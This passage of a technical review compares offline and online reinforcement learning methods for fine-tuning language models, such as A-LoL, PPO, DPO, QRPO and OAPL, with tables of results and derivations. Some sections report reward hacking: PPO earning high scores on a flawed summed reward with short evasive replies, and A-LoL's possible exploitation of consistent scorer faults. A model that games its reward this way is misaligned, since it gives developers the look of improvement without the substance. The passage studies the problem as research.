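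Two results suggest that PPO's main problem was not its small batches of 16 replies. Baheti and colleagues also tried batches of 128 and got worse results. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and graded it with the same OpenAssistant model that Baheti and colleagues used for testing. Their basic PPO, with batches of 64, already scored 0.706, compared with 0.532 for supervised fine-tuning. Larger batches and other refinements raised this only to 0.718, although they mattered much more for programming tasks.

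In that study, DPO scored 0.611. The similar scores for supervised training and DPO suggest that the two papers' scales differ only by a factor of 100. If so, the best A-LoL variant's 57.9 would be far below the score of a well-tuned PPO. The size of the gap is uncertain because the studies used different base models and Xu and colleagues allowed replies of 256 tokens. Still, the A-LoL experiment shows only that A-LoL beat one PPO run that had gone wrong, which is not enough to conclude that offline training beats PPO on this dataset.

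Human judges in Xu and colleagues' study also preferred PPO to DPO, by 45% to 29% with the rest tied. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness partly to its loss, which depends only on the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. A model can therefore minimise the loss by making the rejected reply impossible while moving most of the probability to a third reply that appears nowhere in the data. A-LoL avoids this problem because each of its updates directly raises the probability of a reply that scored well.

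### What fresh responses add

DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these effects by running DPO with different amounts of fresh data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. The Math500 column gives accuracy on mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval column gives the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

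| Training | Generator updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved only about half the improvement of online DPO. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than whether the responses came from a recent version of the model. On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but training was unstable at that interval on open-ended instructions.

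A-LoL also trains on a fixed dataset, so it would probably benefit from fresh responses too, though Lanchantin and colleagues did not test it. Xu and colleagues saw a similar benefit on HH-RLHF itself, where DPO's score rose from 0.611 to 0.678 when they used the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, as training data.

### QRPO and fixed targets

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) is the later method whose data requirements are closest to A-LoL's, since it also learns offline from single responses with numerical scores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) present this as filling a gap between DPO and online methods, although A-LoL had done the same two years earlier. A-LoL keeps increasing the probability of every response it retains, whereas QRPO calculates how probable each response should become and trains the model to match that probability.

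The calculation starts from the usual goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The ideal model $\pi^*$ for that goal satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difficulty is estimating $Z(x)$, which depends heavily on rare responses with very high rewards. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take around $10^{40}$ samples. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that $Z(x)$ cancels out.

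QRPO instead replaces the reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given response. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards, so $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with the target model in place of $\pi^*$.

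With $\beta = 0.1$, the term $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.77. A response that beats 90% of the reference model's responses has a target of 0.13, so it should become $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7, times as likely as before. QRPO stops raising its probability once it reaches that level. A response at the median should become about 15 times less likely, even though A-LoL might give it an advantage near zero and ignore it. QRPO thus requires a better response than A-LoL does before it raises the probability, and it also learns from responses that fall below that threshold.

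The QRPO experiments were more careful than A-LoL's in two respects. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each algorithm, across several learning rates and values of $\beta$, and they labelled DPO's pairs with the same reward model that scored QRPO's responses. When training started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, QRPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 50.6% on one dataset and 49.8% on another, compared with 47.7% and 39.4% for DPO. With a Mistral model, QRPO led by about two points on the first dataset and tied on the second. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average and DPO's 30.2%.

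On LeetCode, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the model's score from 20.9% to 18.8%, which is a reason for caution about methods that learn only from good examples. A-LoL weights its examples more finely than supervised fine-tuning does, but it also learns only by raising the probability of good responses.

The experiments also suggest when existing responses are good enough to train on. Most algorithms did best on the original responses when a stronger model had written them. On the lower-quality dataset, most did better after the researchers replaced its responses with the starting model's own. By this standard, HH-RLHF favoured A-LoL, since the preferred replies scored 50.3 and the reference model's own replies scored 44.7.

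### OAPL and stale data

A 2026 method called OAPL tests how old a model's own responses can be before they stop being useful. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use the same equation as QRPO but replace the reference model with the older copy of the model that generated the responses. They estimate the prompt's constant from a group of $G$ responses:

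$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

This is close to the group's average reward when $\beta$ is large, much like A-LoL's value estimate, and approaches the group's best reward when $\beta$ is small. The idea comes from *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), which estimated values in advance from the reference model's responses, as A-LoL does, but then trained on newly generated responses. OAPL uses no importance weights or clipping.

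On three sets of competition mathematics problems, OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance weights, even though OAPL updated its generator only every 50 steps and GRPO's data were at most one step old. For programming, the team generated eight responses to each prompt, trained on those same responses for about 400 steps, and then repeated this once with new responses to 4,000 prompts. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 responses compared with DeepCoder's 650,000 or so. The comparison somewhat favors OAPL because the team reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

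The theory behind OAPL is more complicated than it looks from the equation. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use one value of $\beta$ to estimate the advantages and a much smaller one in the training loss. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) explains that methods of this kind target a different policy from the one in the standard theory, and that this policy is sensitive to how the advantages are normalised. A modified method based on that analysis was more stable than OAPL on older data.

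OAPL's success supports A-LoL's premise that training doesn't need new responses at every step. It also supports leaving out importance weights, as A-LoL's reference-free variant does. But OAPL learns from the model's own recent output, both good and bad, and replaces that output from time to time. Ritter and colleagues leave training on human-written data to future work. Baheti and colleagues proposed extending A-LoL by adding new high-advantage responses to the dataset during training, which would address A-LoL's main disadvantage relative to these later methods.

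## Discarding negative-advantage data and robustness to noise

A-LoL discards every response that scores no better than expected, whereas QRPO and OAPL learn from bad responses as well as good ones. Baheti and colleagues reason that the discarded responses may not help the target model improve on the reference model, and they say that discarding them makes A-LoL resilient to noisy data.

### What the filter does

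Consider a prompt with many responses in the data, and let $\mu(y)$ be the proportion of them that are $y$. With uniform sampling and no importance weight, A-LoL minimises

$$-\sum_y \mu(y)\,\max(A(y),0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y)$$

A model that could fit any distribution would reach the minimum at

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,\max(A(y),0)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\max(A(y'),0)}$$

which is a filtered and reweighted copy of the data. Take the earlier example, with a value estimate of 0.45 and three equally common responses with rewards of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30. The model would end up giving them probabilities of 6/7, 1/7 and 0. Maximising expected reward would mean always giving the 0.75 response, so A-LoL's update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. It does have a useful property, though. Every response it keeps beats the value estimate, so the fitted model's average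 reward does too.

A-LoL never directly lowers a response's probability. Bad responses become less likely only because better ones take up more of the total.

On HH-RLHF, A-LoL trains on one reply per conversation, so discarding a reply also removes its prompt. This removes about a third of the conversations from training, and the model has to generalise to them from the remaining ones.

### Evidence from HH-RLHF

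In the sampling ablation on HH-RLHF, uniform sampling gave better results with negative advantages set to zero than with them left in.

This supports discarding negative-advantage data in A-LoL as it stands, but A-LoL handles that data badly. Its clipped importance weight never falls below 0.1, so each time a bad response is sampled, training lowers its probability further, however unlikely it already is. PPO's clip stops these updates once the importance ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. The ablation didn't test that safeguard.

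Baheti and colleagues also read the 50 preferred replies with the lowest advantages. They judged 26 unsafe because of offensive statements or malicious advice, and found inappropriate opinions in 2 more. The other 22 were not high quality either. An offensive-language classifier flagged 118 of the 1,000 lowest-advantage replies. Human labelers had preferred all of these replies to an alternative, which can easily happen when both replies in a pair are bad. The filter therefore removes some bad replies that can't be identified from preference labels alone.

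The 50 replies were the most extreme 0.1% of the 46,000 that A-LoL discarded. The researchers did not report on a random sample of the discarded replies, or on how many unsafe replies remained in the training set. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the filter is near the threshold, where a small error in the reward or value estimate can change whether a reply is kept.

### Training on downvoted Reddit replies

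To test robustness more directly, Baheti and colleagues built two training sets from Reddit, one of 88,000 replies with scores of at least 66 and the other of 87,000 replies with scores of −6 or lower. They fine-tuned DialoGPT, a 355-million-parameter dialogue model, separately on each set to produce two reference models, then trained each reference model further with each method. The reward was the sum of the five scores described earlier, with a maximum of 5. The test set contained equal numbers of upvoted and downvoted exchanges.

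| Method | Trained on upvoted replies | Trained on downvoted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Weighted behaviour cloning | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| R-LoL | 2.95 | 2.91 |
| A-LoL reference-free | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL sequence | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| A-LoL KL | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| PPO | 3.06 | 3.06 |

A-LoL discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. All four variants trained on downvoted replies beat the reference model trained on upvoted replies. Baheti and colleagues conclude that A-LoL nearly closes the gap between training on good data and training on bad data.

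However, that gap was only 0.06 to begin with. The "bad" data were nearly as good as the "good" data by these five scorers, and the model trained on them was slightly more engaging (0.49 against 0.47). People may downvote a reply because they disagree with it, which doesn't necessarily make it less fluent or safe. For A-LoL sequence, the best variant, the gap grew to 0.10. The experiment shows that A-LoL can find useful examples among unpopular replies, but it is a weak test of robustness to bad ones.

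The results show a clear benefit from using advantages. Raw rewards probably helped little because most replies had fairly high totals. When weighted by raw reward, a reply that scores 3.3 counts only about 1.3 times as much as one that scores 2.5. With a value estimate of 2.9, A-LoL would keep the first reply and discard the second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding negative-advantage data, because A-LoL reference-free also weights and samples its examples by advantage.

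PPO scored 3.06 on both datasets by writing short, generic replies, such as "I'm not sure what you mean," which averaged under six words. They scored very well on fluency, safety and unusual vocabulary, but engagement fell to 0.34, and the ratio of distinct three-word sequences was at most 0.031, compared with about 0.7 for A-LoL sequence. PPO exploited a weakness in the summed reward. A-LoL could not easily do the same because it learned only from replies that people had written, which is an advantage of offline training when the reward is flawed. However, PPO's settings came from the HH-RLHF experiment, where it had also produced short, evasive replies.

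### Unfaithful answers about Wikipedia

Wizard of Wikipedia is a better test because its faults are well documented. One speaker answers using a passage from Wikipedia, but earlier researchers found that only 24% of the responses were fully faithful to the passage. They rewrote unfaithful responses to create FaithDial, a smaller, cleaner dataset. Baheti and colleagues trained models on each dataset and on both together, and tested them all on FaithDial. The reward was the sum of scores for faithfulness, fluency, engagement and unusual vocabulary. The arrows show the change from the reference model to A-LoL sequence.

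| Training data | Responses | Discarded | Total reward | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 69,000 | 39% | 2.52 → 2.88 | 0.64 → 0.91 |
| FaithDial | 18,300 | 10% | 2.89 → 2.94 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Both | 87,300 | 55% | 2.80 → 2.93 | 0.90 → 0.97 |

Trained only on the noisy data, A-LoL sequence nearly matched the total reward of ordinary fine-tuning on the clean data, though it was less faithful. It also copied less from the passage than any other model trained on the noisy data. Adding the noisy data to the clean data lowered the reference model's reward by 0.09 but A-LoL sequence's by only 0.01. This is the paper's best evidence that A-LoL tolerates bad responses when the reward can identify them.

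The filter depends heavily on the reference model. A-LoL discarded 55% of the merged data, some 19,000 more responses than if it had made the same choices as on the separate datasets, which would have discarded about 33%. This is probably because the reference model trained on both datasets was more faithful than the one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia alone and so set a higher standard.

The 10% figure for FaithDial is surprisingly low. Human responses in its test set averaged 2.76, below the reference model's 2.89, so one might expect A-LoL to discard many similar training responses. Either a few very low scores pulled down the human average or the value estimates were too low.

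On the commonsense task, A-LoL discarded 32% of the data, and A-LoL sequence raised the average score from 84.6 to 93.0.

### Bad responses and bad rewards

None of these experiments tested A-LoL with bad rewards, for example by adding random errors to the scores. In the Reddit, Wikipedia and commonsense experiments, the scorers that selected the training data also graded the results. If a scorer had a consistent fault, A-LoL could learn to exploit it, which would raise the reported score.

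Responses with the highest scores also tend to be those whose scores are too high. If true quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and the value estimate is accurate, then on average half of a response's measured advantage is error. The responses A-LoL keeps would still be better than average, so it can tolerate some random error, but A-LoL has no protection against consistent errors. If a reward model overrates evasive replies, those replies get higher advantages, and priority sampling draws them more often.

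Baheti and colleagues acknowledge that A-LoL is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task, but they consider it less vulnerable than other reinforcement learning methods. They recommend inspecting and cleaning both the reward models and the data before training. They note that a single reward hides disagreement between people about what makes a good response. The reward also has to measure what the developer wants to improve. In a preliminary translation experiment, they used a reward that compared meanings across languages, and A-LoL failed to improve metrics that count matching words.

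The paper also lists uniformly bad data as a limitation, on the grounds that most advantages would be negative and A-LoL would have little to train on. That is true if the reference model is better than the data. But a reference model trained on the same bad data will be about equally bad, so many responses will still have positive advantages, and A-LoL would reinforce the least bad ones. A developer could guard against this by also requiring a minimum reward.

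### Why negative examples can cause collapse

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple way to learn from both good and bad responses written by another model. They average the following update over those responses, with no importance weight:

$$(R(y) - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $V$ is a baseline that the developer can adjust. In online training, the baseline affects only how noisy the updates are, but with outside data it changes what the model learns. If rewards are 0 or 1, setting $V=0$ gives supervised fine-tuning on the successes, and setting $V=1$ trains only on the failures.

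Their main theorem applies to a model with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. Let $V^\mu$ be the average reward of the data. Training changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\mu(y)\,(R(y)-V) \;-\; (V^\mu - V)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the second term lowers a response's logit more strongly as the response becomes more likely. Training settles on a mix of responses whose average reward is at least as high as that of the data. If $V$ equals $V^\mu$, the second term disappears, the logits keep moving apart, and the response with the largest $\mu(y)(R(y)-V)$ usually ends up with all the probability. A common, fairly good response can therefore win over a rare, excellent one. The range of responses also collapses if $V$ is above $V^\mu$.

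This helps explain why discarding negative-advantage data suits A-LoL. Its value estimate is the reference model's expected reward, which should be close to $V^\mu$ when that model imitates the data well. Keeping the negatives would therefore put A-LoL near the point of collapse, while discarding them keeps it stable by leaving only positive weights. The theorem also suggests another problem with A-LoL KL, which effectively subtracts a constant from every advantage. This is equivalent to raising the baseline, which moves training toward collapse.

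Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each problem, they generated eight responses from a copy of the model whose weights were updated only every 250 training steps. All seven Llama runs collapsed when the baseline equaled the average reward of each group of responses. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, on a scale where correct answers earned 1 and incorrect ones −1, kept training stable. Performance generally improved as the baseline approached the average from below, so the best setting still made most incorrect answers less likely. These results provide more support for limiting the influence of negative-advantage responses than for discarding them.

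*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets lowering the baseline $V$ by $\delta$ as adding a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on all the data. The change adds $\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ to every update, which keeps the model close to the responses it is learning from.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) separately compared Arnal and colleagues' method with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. The method averaged 48.4% and GRPO averaged 46.4%. The method did better on four benchmarks but worse on AMC and both AIME competitions. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux and colleagues (2025) also found that the baseline was critical to performance when training on outside data with negative examples.

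### Incorrect programs as training data

Two 2026 studies from the same group tested training on incorrect as well as correct programs, using a fixed set written by humans. One of them, *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026), compared supervised fine-tuning with a method that makes correct programs more likely and incorrect ones less likely. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning solved 9.2% of introductory problems at the first attempt, compared with 7.7% for the method that used incorrect programs. On competition problems, that method solved 2.7%, while supervised fine-tuning and the original model each solved 1.4%.

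Most of that gain didn't require negative updates. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that gave incorrect programs a small positive weight, so it never directly lowered any program's probability, and it solved 2.4% of the competition problems.

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained six models on 8,321 correct and incorrect programs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, rose from 64% to 79% after one pass through the data but fell to 0% after ten. The researchers tracked the gap between the scores of each model's highest-scoring next token and the token in the data. This gap usually grew faster on incorrect programs than on correct ones, and they identify its growth on incorrect programs as a primary factor in the collapse.

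Arnal and colleagues' theorem probably explains the collapse. Anand and colleagues centred the advantages in each group of four programs on zero, which puts the baseline where the theorem predicts collapse. They suggest stopping early or bringing in new examples, but did not fully test these remedies. They also did not train a version without negative-advantage data, so the study can't show that discarding it would have prevented the collapse.

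### A-LoL in negotiation

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao et al., 2026) compared A-LoL with Judge Policy Optimization (JPO), a method that uses negatives. Each method trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of earlier negotiations to negotiate with another language model. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same separate system to choose which emotion to express. JPO scores each turn and limits negative updates with PPO's clip and a KL penalty.

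The table shows the average utility and its standard deviation. Utility is how far the final deal moves from the other side's opening position toward the agent's target, as a percentage of the distance between the two. It is zero if there is no deal.

| Task | A-LoL | JPO |
|---|---|---|
| Debt recovery | 77.5 ± 28.3 | 72.2 ± 37.5 |
| Disaster rescue | 10.0 ± 30.8 | 30.0 ± 45.8 |
| Hospital scheduling | 35.0 ± 48.9 | 45.0 ± 49.7 |
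| Student sleep | 47.2 ± 25.7 | 52.6 ± 26.6 |

JPO did better on three of the four tasks, but each task had only 20 test scenarios. The averages and spreads for disaster rescue suggest that almost every negotiation scored either 0 or 100. If so, JPO's 20-point lead comes from four negotiations. If the results are independent, the 95% margins of error for the four differences range from about 16 to 31 points, and no difference exceeds its margin.

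In a separate experiment on debt recovery, Long and colleagues varied how much weight JPO gives to negative examples. Utility was 73.2 with no weight, 69.3 with a quarter, 82.5 with half, 76.4 with three-quarters and 72.2 with full weight. Half weight did best, but the results vary unevenly and come from only 20 scenarios, so they are weak evidence for any particular setting.

JPO's negative examples were also milder than many of the responses A-LoL is designed to discard. According to Long and colleagues, JPO trained only on the top quarter of turns, ranked by a combination of the turn's own score and the outcome of the whole negotiation. Its negative examples were therefore turns that scored below average but still made the top quarter, often because the negotiation went well.
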